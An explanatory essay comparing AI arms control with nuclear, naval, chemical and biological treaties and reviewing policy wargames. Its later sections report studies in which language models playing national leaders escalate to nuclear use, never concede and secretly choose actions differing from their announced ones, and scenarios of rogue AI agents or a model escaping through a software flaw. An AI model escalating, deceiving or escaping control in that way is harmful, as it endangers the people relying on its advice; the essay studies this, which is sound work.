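The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969, when the Soviets had nearly caught up with the Americans in long-range missiles. In 1972 the two governments froze the number of missile launchers on each side for five years. They also signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each side only two small missile defence sites, so that neither could hope to shield itself from retaliation. The freeze left the Soviets with about 1,600 land-based long-range missiles to the Americans' 1,054, but the Americans had more bombers and more warheads, so the two sides were at parity despite the unequal numbers.

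The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to check each other's compliance and promised not to interfere with them. Negotiators limited launchers because satellites could photograph missile silos but couldn't count the warheads inside. Both countries exploited this by fitting several warheads to each missile, adding thousands during the 1970s. A limit on AI computing could have a similar effect, because a state that accepted a cap on chips would have a strong incentive to improve its algorithms.

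In 1983 American satellites caught one large violation, a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow it. The Soviets denied the violation for years, admitted it in 1989 and then dismantled the radar. The United States left the treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences against countries such as North Korea.

In later treaties, the two sides also used inspectors. New START came into force in 2011 and, as the Kyiv Independent reports, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all. An inspector could choose a missile at short notice, and the hosts would open its nose to show the warheads, which stayed under covers so that the inspector could count them without learning how they worked. This procedure shows that patient engineering can sometimes reduce the trade-off between reassuring a rival and exposing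 secrets.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes a US government assessment that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024. Regular inspections could have helped to settle the question. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to respect its main limits for another year, without verification, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump's government never formally replied. Russia then said it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. AP's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty* (2026) reports that no caps applied to the two largest arsenals for the first time in more than half a century.

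Besides parity and countable launchers, these treaties depended on the fact that extra warheads add little to a country's safety once it can be sure of retaliating, so it can agree to stop at some number. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI would stop being useful. This may be the most important difference between the two technologies, because a state that expects every improvement to matter will never feel that it has enough. If Fearon (in Kreps and colleagues) is right that a well-protected nuclear arsenal would still deter a country with AGI, then AI's military value is also limited, though its economic value may not be.

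### Chips and fissile material

Fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes in a nuclear weapon, is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain, so the IAEA concentrates on it. Advanced chips look like the nearest equivalent in AI. When the United States restricted their sale to China in October 2022, some people called the policy "a new domain of non-proliferation", according to The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war*.

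| | Weapons-grade uranium and plutonium | Advanced AI chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bottleneck | A small number of enrichment and reprocessing plants | A few factories, mainly in Taiwan, that depend on machines from one Dutch company |
| Amount needed | Kilograms for one bomb | Tens of thousands of chips or more for a leading model |
| Physical traces | Radiation, and particles that inspectors can find years later | Heat and power use at large sites, but almost nothing from a single chip |
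| Civilian use | Very little | Most of the market |
| Use from abroad | Impossible | Easy, through rented cloud computing |
| Reuse | Each bomb needs its own material | One training run produces a model that its holders can copy without limit |
| Useful life | Decades or much longer | A few years at the leading edge |
| Usual owner | Governments | Companies |

The bottleneck is the strongest part of the comparison. In some ways it is narrower for chips, since many countries have uranium but none outside the American-led group can yet make the best chips cheaply and in quantity. Chips are also harder to smuggle in useful amounts, because a leading AI laboratory needs a great many crates of them, while enough plutonium for a bomb fits in a suitcase.

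Civilian use is the first problem with the comparison. Almost nobody needs weapons-grade uranium for business, so inspectors can treat any unexplained quantity as suspicious. Banks, hospitals and film studios all use AI chips, so a country with 100,000 of them may be doing nothing unusual. Companies also have a commercial reason to sell them widely. Buyers can avoid border controls altogether by renting access to chips. A Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents found at least eleven organisations seeking to use restricted American chips through cloud services (cited in Dodge and Hochberg, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*).

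A more basic problem is that AI models can be copied. A thief who steals a bomb design still has to obtain uranium, but a stolen AI model can run on far fewer chips than were needed to train it. Chip controls therefore do much more to stop a country from training its own model than from using someone else's.

Rapid technical change also makes any fixed limit on computing less effective over time. The IAEA, by contrast, has used the same 8 and 25 kilograms for decades. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) cites an estimate that the computing a given sum can buy doubles every 12 to 16 months. At that rate, the same budget would buy 8 to 16 times as much after four years. Better algorithms weaken a limit further by reducing the computing a model needs. Suppose a treaty caps training runs just below what a dangerous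 model requires, and that this requirement then halves every year. After three years, the cap would allow nearly eight times the necessary computing. SALT's negotiators took two and a half years to agree on a freeze, but a treaty on chips would need an institution able to tighten the limit every few months.

One benefit of rapid change for those who control the chip supply is that smuggled chips soon fall behind, while a hidden store of plutonium stays usable for generations. Dodge and Hochberg put the useful life of the chip bottleneck at five to ten years. That might be long enough to negotiate an agreement, but a nonproliferation system built only on chips would probably not last as long as the one built on uranium.

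### Can the weaker side afford to talk?

Niall Ferguson compares the present to the four years when only the United States had atomic weapons. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed Mythos, a model that had found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software. Ferguson fears that China's leaders may expect an American cyberattack and act first, perhaps by taking control of Taiwan's trade and then its chip factories. He recommends a détente in which the United States restrains itself and the two powers cooperate to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, much as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons in the late 1960s.

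Ferguson recognises a problem with the comparison, since the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up. Ferguson argues that China needs limits now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. But the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, and it chose to build its own bomb. China has taken a similar position on its nuclear weapons. Liang reports that in February 2026 China's disarmament ambassador refused to join negotiations "at this stage" and said that Russia and the United States had to make cuts first. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), Trump said in October that China could match the American arsenal within five years. If China's leaders agree, they have a good reason to delay negotiations.

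Equality can matter for prestige as well as safety. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, told Michigan Public (2026) that Russia wants to be an equal partner to the United States and that its arsenal is one way to claim that status. An AI treaty that locked in an American lead would offer China neither safety nor status. Talks about accidents require smaller concessions, and the nuclear record on them is more encouraging. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported in December that all three governments would hold such talks, ten months after China refused to negotiate cuts.

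### Too early or too late

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg agree with Niall Ferguson that China has reason to want AI limits because it is behind, and conclude that the United States should refuse them. They expect American companies to obey a treaty and Chinese ones to ignore it. They call AI arms control a category error, because negotiators can count and cap weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability. The same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email, so an inspector could not detect misuse by taking an inventory. They want the United States to deny chips, software and talent to its adversaries and to develop AI as fast as possible. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the article's middle section, which contains much of the argument about verification.

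Less than a week earlier, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argued nearly the opposite in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*. They think leading AI laboratories can change global security faster than governments can write rules, and warn that decisions about releasing a model can directly affect the danger from nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They want governments, companies and security experts to shape the technology together before choices made now become hard to reverse. Shaw and colleagues belong to a group that organized an April meeting of more than 100 experts at Asilomar in California. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) describe the meeting in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*.

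Nuclear history offers some support for starting negotiations early. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, governments agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had stationed them there. In the first SALT talks, the superpowers missed the chance to ban missiles with multiple warheads before they had deployed many. Kissinger later said he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully. But the Baruch Plan, which was also early, failed. Early agreement is easiest when nobody badly wants what it would forbid, which is not the case with advanced AI.

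Dodge and Hochberg also note that Germany broke the Versailles Treaty after the First World War and that the Soviets violated several arms agreements. They add that Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s to share civilian nuclear technology, helped some countries towards a bomb. This is a serious warning for anyone who hopes to secure restraint by sharing AI. The Versailles example supports their argument less because, as they acknowledge, other governments knew about the German violations and lacked the will to act, so better inspection would not have helped. Denying chips to China needs the same will, and they complain that the United States and its allies do not enforce their current controls rigorously.

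The main weakness of their alternative is that it depends on stopping chip smuggling without China's help, even though they present that smuggling as proof that nobody could enforce an AI treaty. Export controls can succeed by slowing a rival down, while enforcing a treaty requires detecting cheating before it becomes dangerous. Still, any method that could trace chips well enough to keep them out of China would also help to verify a treaty.

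They also cite the strategist Colin Gray, who held that real limits between such adversaries are politically impossible. The 1972 Moscow summit is hard to reconcile with this, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed the missile agreements there less than three weeks after Nixon ordered the mining of the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* treats the summit as a reason for optimism.

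The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Dodge and Hochberg argue against treaties that would limit how far states can develop AI, while Shaw and colleagues are concerned in part with what companies release. A company can hold back a dangerous model without China's agreement, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Dodge and Hochberg themselves call controlling the spread of the most advanced AI "incredibly important".

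### How much a few cases can prove

Zaidi and Dafoe treat the whole effort of the 1940s as a single observation, whose outcome one large shock could have changed. For example, they mention a historian's speculation that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. They therefore pay more attention to how officials reasoned than to the outcome, though they know much more about the Americans' reasoning than the Soviets'.

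The successes are also not independent of each other, because the same two governments negotiated SALT, the ABM Treaty and New START, and each agreement built on the one before. By 1972 they had rough parity, good satellites and a shared memory of the Cuban missile crisis, so nobody can tell which of these mattered most or whether an AI agreement could succeed without one of them. At their heights, the two superpowers' arsenals held more than 60,000 weapons, and Niall Ferguson puts today's world total at about 12,300. Much of that decline followed the end of the Cold War, which treaties alone did not bring about.

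SALT disproves the idea that bitter rivals never limit their most important weapons, and the Krasnoyarsk radar shows that a treaty can survive a serious violation. Neither case is a basis for estimating how likely China and the United States are to accept limits on AI, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits only after each had enough weapons to destroy the other.

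## Comparisons with naval, chemical and biological arms control

Ships, chemicals and microbes may be closer comparisons for AI than nuclear weapons, which have no commercial use. Governments tried to restrain the military uses of all three while traders, factories and hospitals kept using them. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, find the best parallel in the decades around 1900, when states struggled to control the weapons produced by the industrial revolution. The leading military powers met to discuss limits in seventeen years between 1874 and 1938. Some meetings produced no agreement, and several agreements collapsed in wartime.

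### Balloons and gas at The Hague

In 1899, governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to drop projectiles from balloons for five years, and not to use projectiles meant to spread asphyxiating gas. They did so four years before the Wright brothers first flew. A second conference in 1907 renewed the balloon ban, which had lapsed, and forbade the bombardment of undefended towns by any means. Germany and France did not sign the renewal.

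A month after the First World War began, a German airship bombed Liège and killed nine civilians. The gas declaration also failed. In April 1915, near Ypres, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine into the French and British lines. When the Allies protested, Germany replied that the declaration covered only projectiles, although it had already fired gas shells twice, without effect. Within months the British were using canisters too, and before long both sides were firing gas from artillery.

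The negotiators of 1899 correctly guessed which inventions would cause trouble, but not how armies would use them. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that early bans work better when they specify the intended harm rather than the technical means. In 1995, for example, governments banned lasers meant to blind people permanently, and armies have not fielded them. This is a problem for AI, because the limits that look easiest to check, such as a cap on the computing used in a training run, are technical. A developer who reached the same capability with less computing could say, as Germany did, that the rule did not apply.

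### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan were heading for an expensive battleship race. In 1922 they agreed with France and Italy to cap the total tonnage of their largest warships, in a ratio of 5 each for Britain and the United States, 3 for Japan, and 1.75 each for France and Italy. The treaty had no inspectors. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains that it hardly needed them, because a warship's guns, armour and engines set it apart from a merchant ship even in the shipyard. Tonnage was harder to check than the number of ships, however, and several Japanese and Italian cruisers secretly exceeded the limit of 10,000 tons.

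Japan's naval planners had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage, not 60. They estimated that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack them would need to be about 50 per cent larger than their own. The American fleet would be 43 per cent larger at a ratio of 10 to 7, and 67 per cent larger at 10 to 6. Japan accepted the lower figure partly because the United States promised not to fortify Guam and the Philippines any further.

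*The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) argues that strategic arms control has succeeded only between equals, or when the weaker side decided it could not win and accepted worse terms. Mahmood finds no agreement between unequal states that took away the leader's advantage or held back the other's development. The Washington Naval Treaty did hold back Japan's shipbuilding, and the United States accepted equality with Britain although it could afford to outbuild it. But Japan's reasons fit Mahmood's exception, since it could not have won a building race against the Americans.

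According to Mahmood, US policymakers want to extend their lead in AI, which some estimates put at six to twelve months, to as much as two years before they bargain. They hope China will then prefer a quick deal to a worse one later. Japan's withdrawal from the Washington Naval Treaty shows a risk in this plan. The treaty's ratio, which allowed Japan fewer warships than the United States or Britain, offended Japanese naval officers from the start. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits expired at the end of 1936, after fourteen years. The treaty ended because Japan no longer wanted it, not because of cheating. A state that accepts a lower rank under pressure may leave as soon as it is able to.

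### Why armies kept their gas in store

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. It let states keep such weapons and provided for no inspections, and many states reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first. In the Second World War, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. Yet the major powers hardly used gas on the battlefield, although Japan used some against China, which had none.

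Scharre and Lamberth attribute this restraint less to the law than to fear of retaliation and the knowledge that gas would not win the war. The rule was also simple. Schelling observed that "no gas" avoids the questions that "some gas" raises about how much, where and against whom.

The rules on bombing were never so simple. When the Second World War began, Britain, France and Germany all promised President Roosevelt that they would spare civilians. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, but at first Germany and Britain tried to confine their attacks on each other to military targets. In August 1940 several German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the Blitz followed.

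Scharre and Lamberth compare a promise of "no AI" in war to a promise of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. Nobody could say what such a promise covered, and no army would keep it. A ban on one narrow use of AI could be as clear as "no gas". A rule that allowed AI weapons against some targets and not others would be more like the rules on bombing, and a single error by an autonomous weapon could cause it to collapse.

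### Inspectors in chemical factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 goes much further than the Geneva Protocol. It bans members from developing, making or keeping chemical weapons, requires them to destroy any they have, and provides for inspections. Such inspections are rare outside the nuclear field. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) identifies only one other major post-war agreement outside that field that required verification, a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that its members have since abandoned.

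The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists by how useful they are for weapons and for industry. A country may keep no more than one tonne in total from the list of the most dangerous chemicals, for research, medicine and protection. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) observe the destruction of weapons and visit civilian plants that handle large amounts of listed chemicals. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, although the host may cover up equipment and papers unrelated to the complaint. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

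By 2022, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed 99 per cent of the stocks they had declared. The Diplomat (2024) reports that the United States has since finished destroying its own, and that China has allowed hundreds of OPCW inspections. But Syria used chemical weapons both before and after it joined.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most useful precedent for inspecting private AI companies. Chemical firms pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets, and governments found rules that both they and the firms could accept. The convention is a weaker guide to whether governments would agree to limit AI, because most armies had already decided they could do without gas.

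### The treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it did not provide for inspections. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was building a new and very large biological weapons programme even as it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, and it continued the programme into the 1990s. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and outsiders could not prove them wrong until after the Cold War. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too.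 Inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme and removed one of the excuses for it.

Negotiators spent more than six years on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention before the United States rejected their draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would expose the secrets of drug companies and of defensive research, and still fail to catch countries that cheated.

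### Which weapons states manage to control

Scharre and Lamberth listed 44 attempts to control weapons, from ancient Indian bans on poisoned arrows to the 2008 convention on cluster munitions. They explain the results by how desirable and how feasible agreement was. Agreement is desirable when a weapon seems more horrible than useful. It is feasible when it is clear what is banned, states are able to comply and can see whether others do, and few states have to agree.

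Whether states give up a weapon depends mostly on how useful it is. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, but states keep them because they are so effective. Complete bans have usually lasted longer than rules about how to use a weapon, and it makes little difference whether an agreement is legally binding. Governments in the Australia Group, for instance, have no treaty but still restrict exports that could help others make chemical or biological weapons.

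Scharre and Lamberth's list contains only six outright failures, among them the medieval popes' ban on the crossbow. This low number does not show that arms control is likely to succeed, because governments mostly negotiate where they see a chance of success, and many of the successes were easy, such as keeping weapons off the moon. Scharre and Lamberth call arms control the exception. They graded the outcomes by their own judgement and did not statistically test the factors they use to explain them, so the study is better at explaining past results than at predicting new ones.

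### The dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe compare technologies by two features. The first is how hard it is to tell military versions from civilian ones, since almost everything an army uses has a civilian counterpart. This depends on whether the two look alike, whether they are made in the same way, where they are deployed, and how fast an owner could convert one into the other. The second is how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology. Inspectors have to see more when weapons are harder to recognise, and they will come across more unrelated secrets when a country uses the technology more widely.

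An example with invented numbers shows why the combination is so much worse than either problem alone. Suppose a treaty is worth 10 to each state. Inspectors need two visits a year for a technology that is easy to recognise and six for one that is not. The host loses secrets worth 1 on each visit if the technology has few uses, and 3 if it has many. The table gives the yearly loss, with some of the cases that Vaynman and Volpe put in each group.

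| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to tell apart | 2 (long-range missiles since 1970) | 6 (warships, aircraft) |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 (nuclear materials, chemical weapons) | 18 (cyber weapons, drones since 2006, satellites since 1970) |

The drawbacks of inspection outweigh the treaty's benefits only in the last group, because inspectors need more visits and each visit reveals more sensitive information. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in this "dead zone."

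To test the idea, they examined every technology that states have used as a weapon or to carry weapons in the modern era, 24 in all. Some of these changed over time, so they counted 29 episodes. They judged that 23 strongly supported their theory, one supported it moderately and five were neutral.

The history of space weapons is the most convincing comparison. When governments signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, satellites were few and specialised, and the superpowers relied on their own intelligence to check for nuclear weapons in orbit. By the late 1970s, armies and shipping companies had come to depend on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Mistrust alone cannot explain the failure, because in 1989 the same two governments were working out intrusive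 inspections for missiles. Scharre and Lamberth point out that both superpowers still cancelled their anti-satellite programmes in the 1980s, so states can sometimes hold back without a treaty.

Other evidence is weaker. Only five episodes fall in the dead zone, and one of them is motor vehicles, which governments may never have wanted to limit. Vaynman and Volpe also give chemical weapons and modern biological weapons the same scores: hard to recognise, little used by armies, and closely related to large civilian industries. Yet they put only biological weapons in the dead zone. Their two measures therefore cannot explain why governments accepted inspectors for chemical weapons but not for biological ones. Timing may have mattered, since governments signed the chemical treaty after the Cold War. Quantity may also have mattered, because an army needs tons of gas but can grow germs from a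 small sample.

### Is AI in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to fail, and most of the evidence on the technology supports them. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a missile with AI software looks just like one without it, and that its owner could install banned software as soon as inspectors left. AI is also harder to control than gas, which only specialised units handled, because armies want to use AI in almost everything they do.

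But the 24 technologies did not include AI. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, and much of military AI fits that description. They note that no international agreement has limited the technologies they excluded, and that governments had little to gain from limiting them. If governments came to see advanced AI as a threat to their survival, they would have much more to gain from limiting it, and might accept inspections they refused for satellites.

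States can also limit what they can see, as the SALT negotiators did with missile launchers, instead of trying to separate military from civilian uses. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about drone swarms could ban all small armed drones, with or without AI. A cap on the largest training runs could cover both companies and armies, so inspectors would not need to know what a model was for. Such limits are easier to check but less attractive to states, because they also reduce civilian benefits.

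Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting how states use AI rather than what AI they have, because other governments can often observe an attack even when they cannot inspect an algorithm. They acknowledge that the victim can then respond only after the damage. That may be acceptable for drones or minor cyberattacks, but not for a system that could disarm a rival on first use.

### Treating AI danger like a disease

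Some writers prefer comparisons that don't start from weapons. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, argues that the Cold War hotline suited arsenals that a few governments controlled, whereas AI models spread through companies and across borders. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many models, Chinese models' share of traffic grew from a small minority in February 2026 to a majority in September.

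A disaster that began in one country could harm its rivals, as an epidemic can. Tech Policy Press's *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites the argument that a cyberattack on much of China's manufacturing would hurt the whole world, as the COVID pandemic did. Pacific Forum argues that China and the United States also share an interest in managing the biological risks of open-source AI.

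Under the International Health Regulations, a state must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an event, such as a disease outbreak, may be an international emergency. The nearest equivalent for AI is the US-Chinese alert system described in Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). That system was still only a plan in November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

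States have reasons to keep quiet even about disease outbreaks. China concealed the extent of the SARS outbreak in early 2003. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID in 2021, other countries banned flights from the region.

States have a stronger reason to hide AI dangers than influenza outbreaks, because the AI systems that create the danger also confer an advantage, while an outbreak does not. A better comparison may be gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous to study it. Honigsbaum (2026), in *Regulate or die!*, likens warnings about superintelligence to the alarm over those experiments. Tabarrok (2026), in *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety*, describes a report by Anthropic on five cases in which researchers used its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development", including military-linked work on viruses.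 Nobody knows whether the researchers meant to build weapons. A government that learned of such work in its own country might see it as a danger to report or a capability to keep. An honest report can also help a rival. If a model escaped by exploiting an unknown software flaw, for example, a proper warning would reveal the flaw.

The history of smallpox shows that states can treat the same thing as a shared hazard and as a weapon. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign to eradicate the disease, and it later donated much of the vaccine. An American, Donald Henderson, led the campaign at the World Health Organization, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. During the same years, according to Alibek, the Soviet military was producing smallpox for use in war. The campaign succeeded because vaccinating people did not require any government to give up or reveal a weapon. Cooperation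 on AI accidents could also succeed if it made no such demand, but it would not limit the military competition.

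## Wargames and simulated crises

No government has yet faced a crisis over AGI, so researchers invent such crises and ask people to respond to them. In a policy wargame, players act as officials or national leaders, receive a scenario and decide what to do. The organisers then tell them what happens next, and the players decide again. Some games train their players, while others help analysts answer a question. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, explain that analysts learn most from how and why players reach their decisions, so they question the players afterwards.

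A wargame cannot show how likely an outcome is. If four of six groups recommended an attack, that would not mean a real government had a two-in-three chance of attacking, because the designers chose the scenario and the players had nothing to lose. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, add that games push players towards action more than real life does, and that organisers usually run them too few times to test the results statistically.

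### American officials and the arrival of AGI

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of "Day After AGI" games. In a typical game, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing the US president's senior security advisers in a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. Halfway through, the organisers change the situation, usually for the worse. Rich Girven of RAND says the games are meant for preparedness rather than prediction.

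*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario about a race with China. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has reached a level of performance it considers AGI, and asks the government for help.

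Players disagreed about whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough to bypass the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about dangers to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Players who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. Everyone had the same intelligence reports, so the disagreement came largely from what players already believed about AGI. Those beliefs were about the value of finishing first and the expected harm from a catastrophe, the same two quantities that determine the outcome in the RAND model of racing.

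In another *Infinite Potential* report, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of a scenario that begins with a huge cyberattack in which hijacked vehicles, robots and drones kill 26 people in Los Angeles. At first, nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators discover that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide. In the first half of the game, the players' policy towards China depended on whom they suspected.

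| Suspected attacker | What players wanted to do about China |
| --- | --- |
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Bring China into a broad international coalition |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate with China at once to lock down networks |

Players thought they could not prepare for a war over Taiwan while asking China for close cooperation, so a wrong guess about the attacker could have been disastrous. They also favoured more aggressive action when they did not know whether further attacks were coming. But they found some measures that made sense no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the cyberdefences of power and water systems.

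The reports on both scenarios describe players' reasoning but don't give the share who chose to cooperate or escalate. RAND's researchers plan to look for trends once they have enough runs. About a third of the 50 people who played the cyberattack scenario were current or former American officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Nobody played the Chinese government in either scenario, so the games show when Americans might offer to cooperate, but not whether China would believe or accept the offer.

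### Rival teams in Intelligence Rising

The game Intelligence Rising usually has four rival teams, which represent governments such as China and the United States as well as technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports the designers' main findings from years of running it. A race generally develops between the companies, which stress safety when they talk to governments but often neglect it internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The designers have become more worried about such attacks over time.

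Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development in these games but did not stop it, and they made the situation less stable. This result is weaker evidence than the players' choices, because the organisers help decide what effect a disruption has.

In Intelligence Rising, the governments that attacked were the ones falling behind, whereas Burdette and Demelash thought a state protecting a monopoly on AGI was more likely to attack. Both can be true, because a player with such a monopoly would have little left to gain, and games seldom continue beyond that point. Sabotage short of war seems to be common in other exercises, including the tabletop games Abecassis described.

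### Language models in the leaders' chairs

Researchers have also had large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the leaders in simulated crises. Governments are unlikely to let a model decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of that decision. But officials may ask models to assess a crisis or draw up options, so a model's tendencies could influence what those officials do.

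*Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which five models played invented countries. All five escalated to some extent, in ways that were hard to predict, and in some cases they used nuclear weapons. The models included early versions of ChatGPT and Claude, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). Developers have replaced these models several times since, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

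The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. Kenneth Payne of King's College London writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the humans and could not properly account for differences between opponents. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, write only that models "can be" more aggressive. Payne and Jensen's team both report that the models' choices shifted when the researchers changed the scenario.

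Lamparth also helped run a game at Stanford's Hoover Institution in which people from government, the armed forces, industry and universities faced a crisis over Taiwan. The players had to decide how best to use a new AI tool as tension rose (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*). Their task is closer to what real governments may face than a contest between two chatbots.

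### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led a fictional nuclear power. On each turn, it assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intended action and then secretly chose its actual one. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time.

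At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, the kind that could destroy the other country. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), instead gives 95 per cent as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear threats or other nuclear signals, a milder step than using the weapons. The table gives the rates for each model.

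| | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Eight of the options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender. No model ever chose one, though models sometimes fought less hard. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom deterred the other side, which de-escalated in response only 25 per cent of the time.

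GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a time limit and in every game with one. It lost all its open-ended games against the other models but won three-quarters of its games with a deadline, partly because its opponents had learned to expect restraint. Payne acknowledges that each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

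All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule that occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, to imitate accidents and unauthorised actions. In one, GPT-5.2 had ordered strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the rule turned them into a full nuclear exchange. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Payne sometimes writes as if GPT-5.2 had been willing to launch a full nuclear exchange. It also points out that both accidental wars ended the game immediately, so nobody could see how the players would have reacted to learning that the war was an accident.

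### Did the models or the rules cause the escalation?

Panda and Reddie think the models escalate because of their training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and far fewer writers have explained how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on rivals believing them, while their private doubts are less likely to reach the training data. Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

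League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory suspect that the rules of the game lead models to escalate. They put models in charge of two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. At first the models set their own goals and avoided war, although they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. They also avoided war after the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

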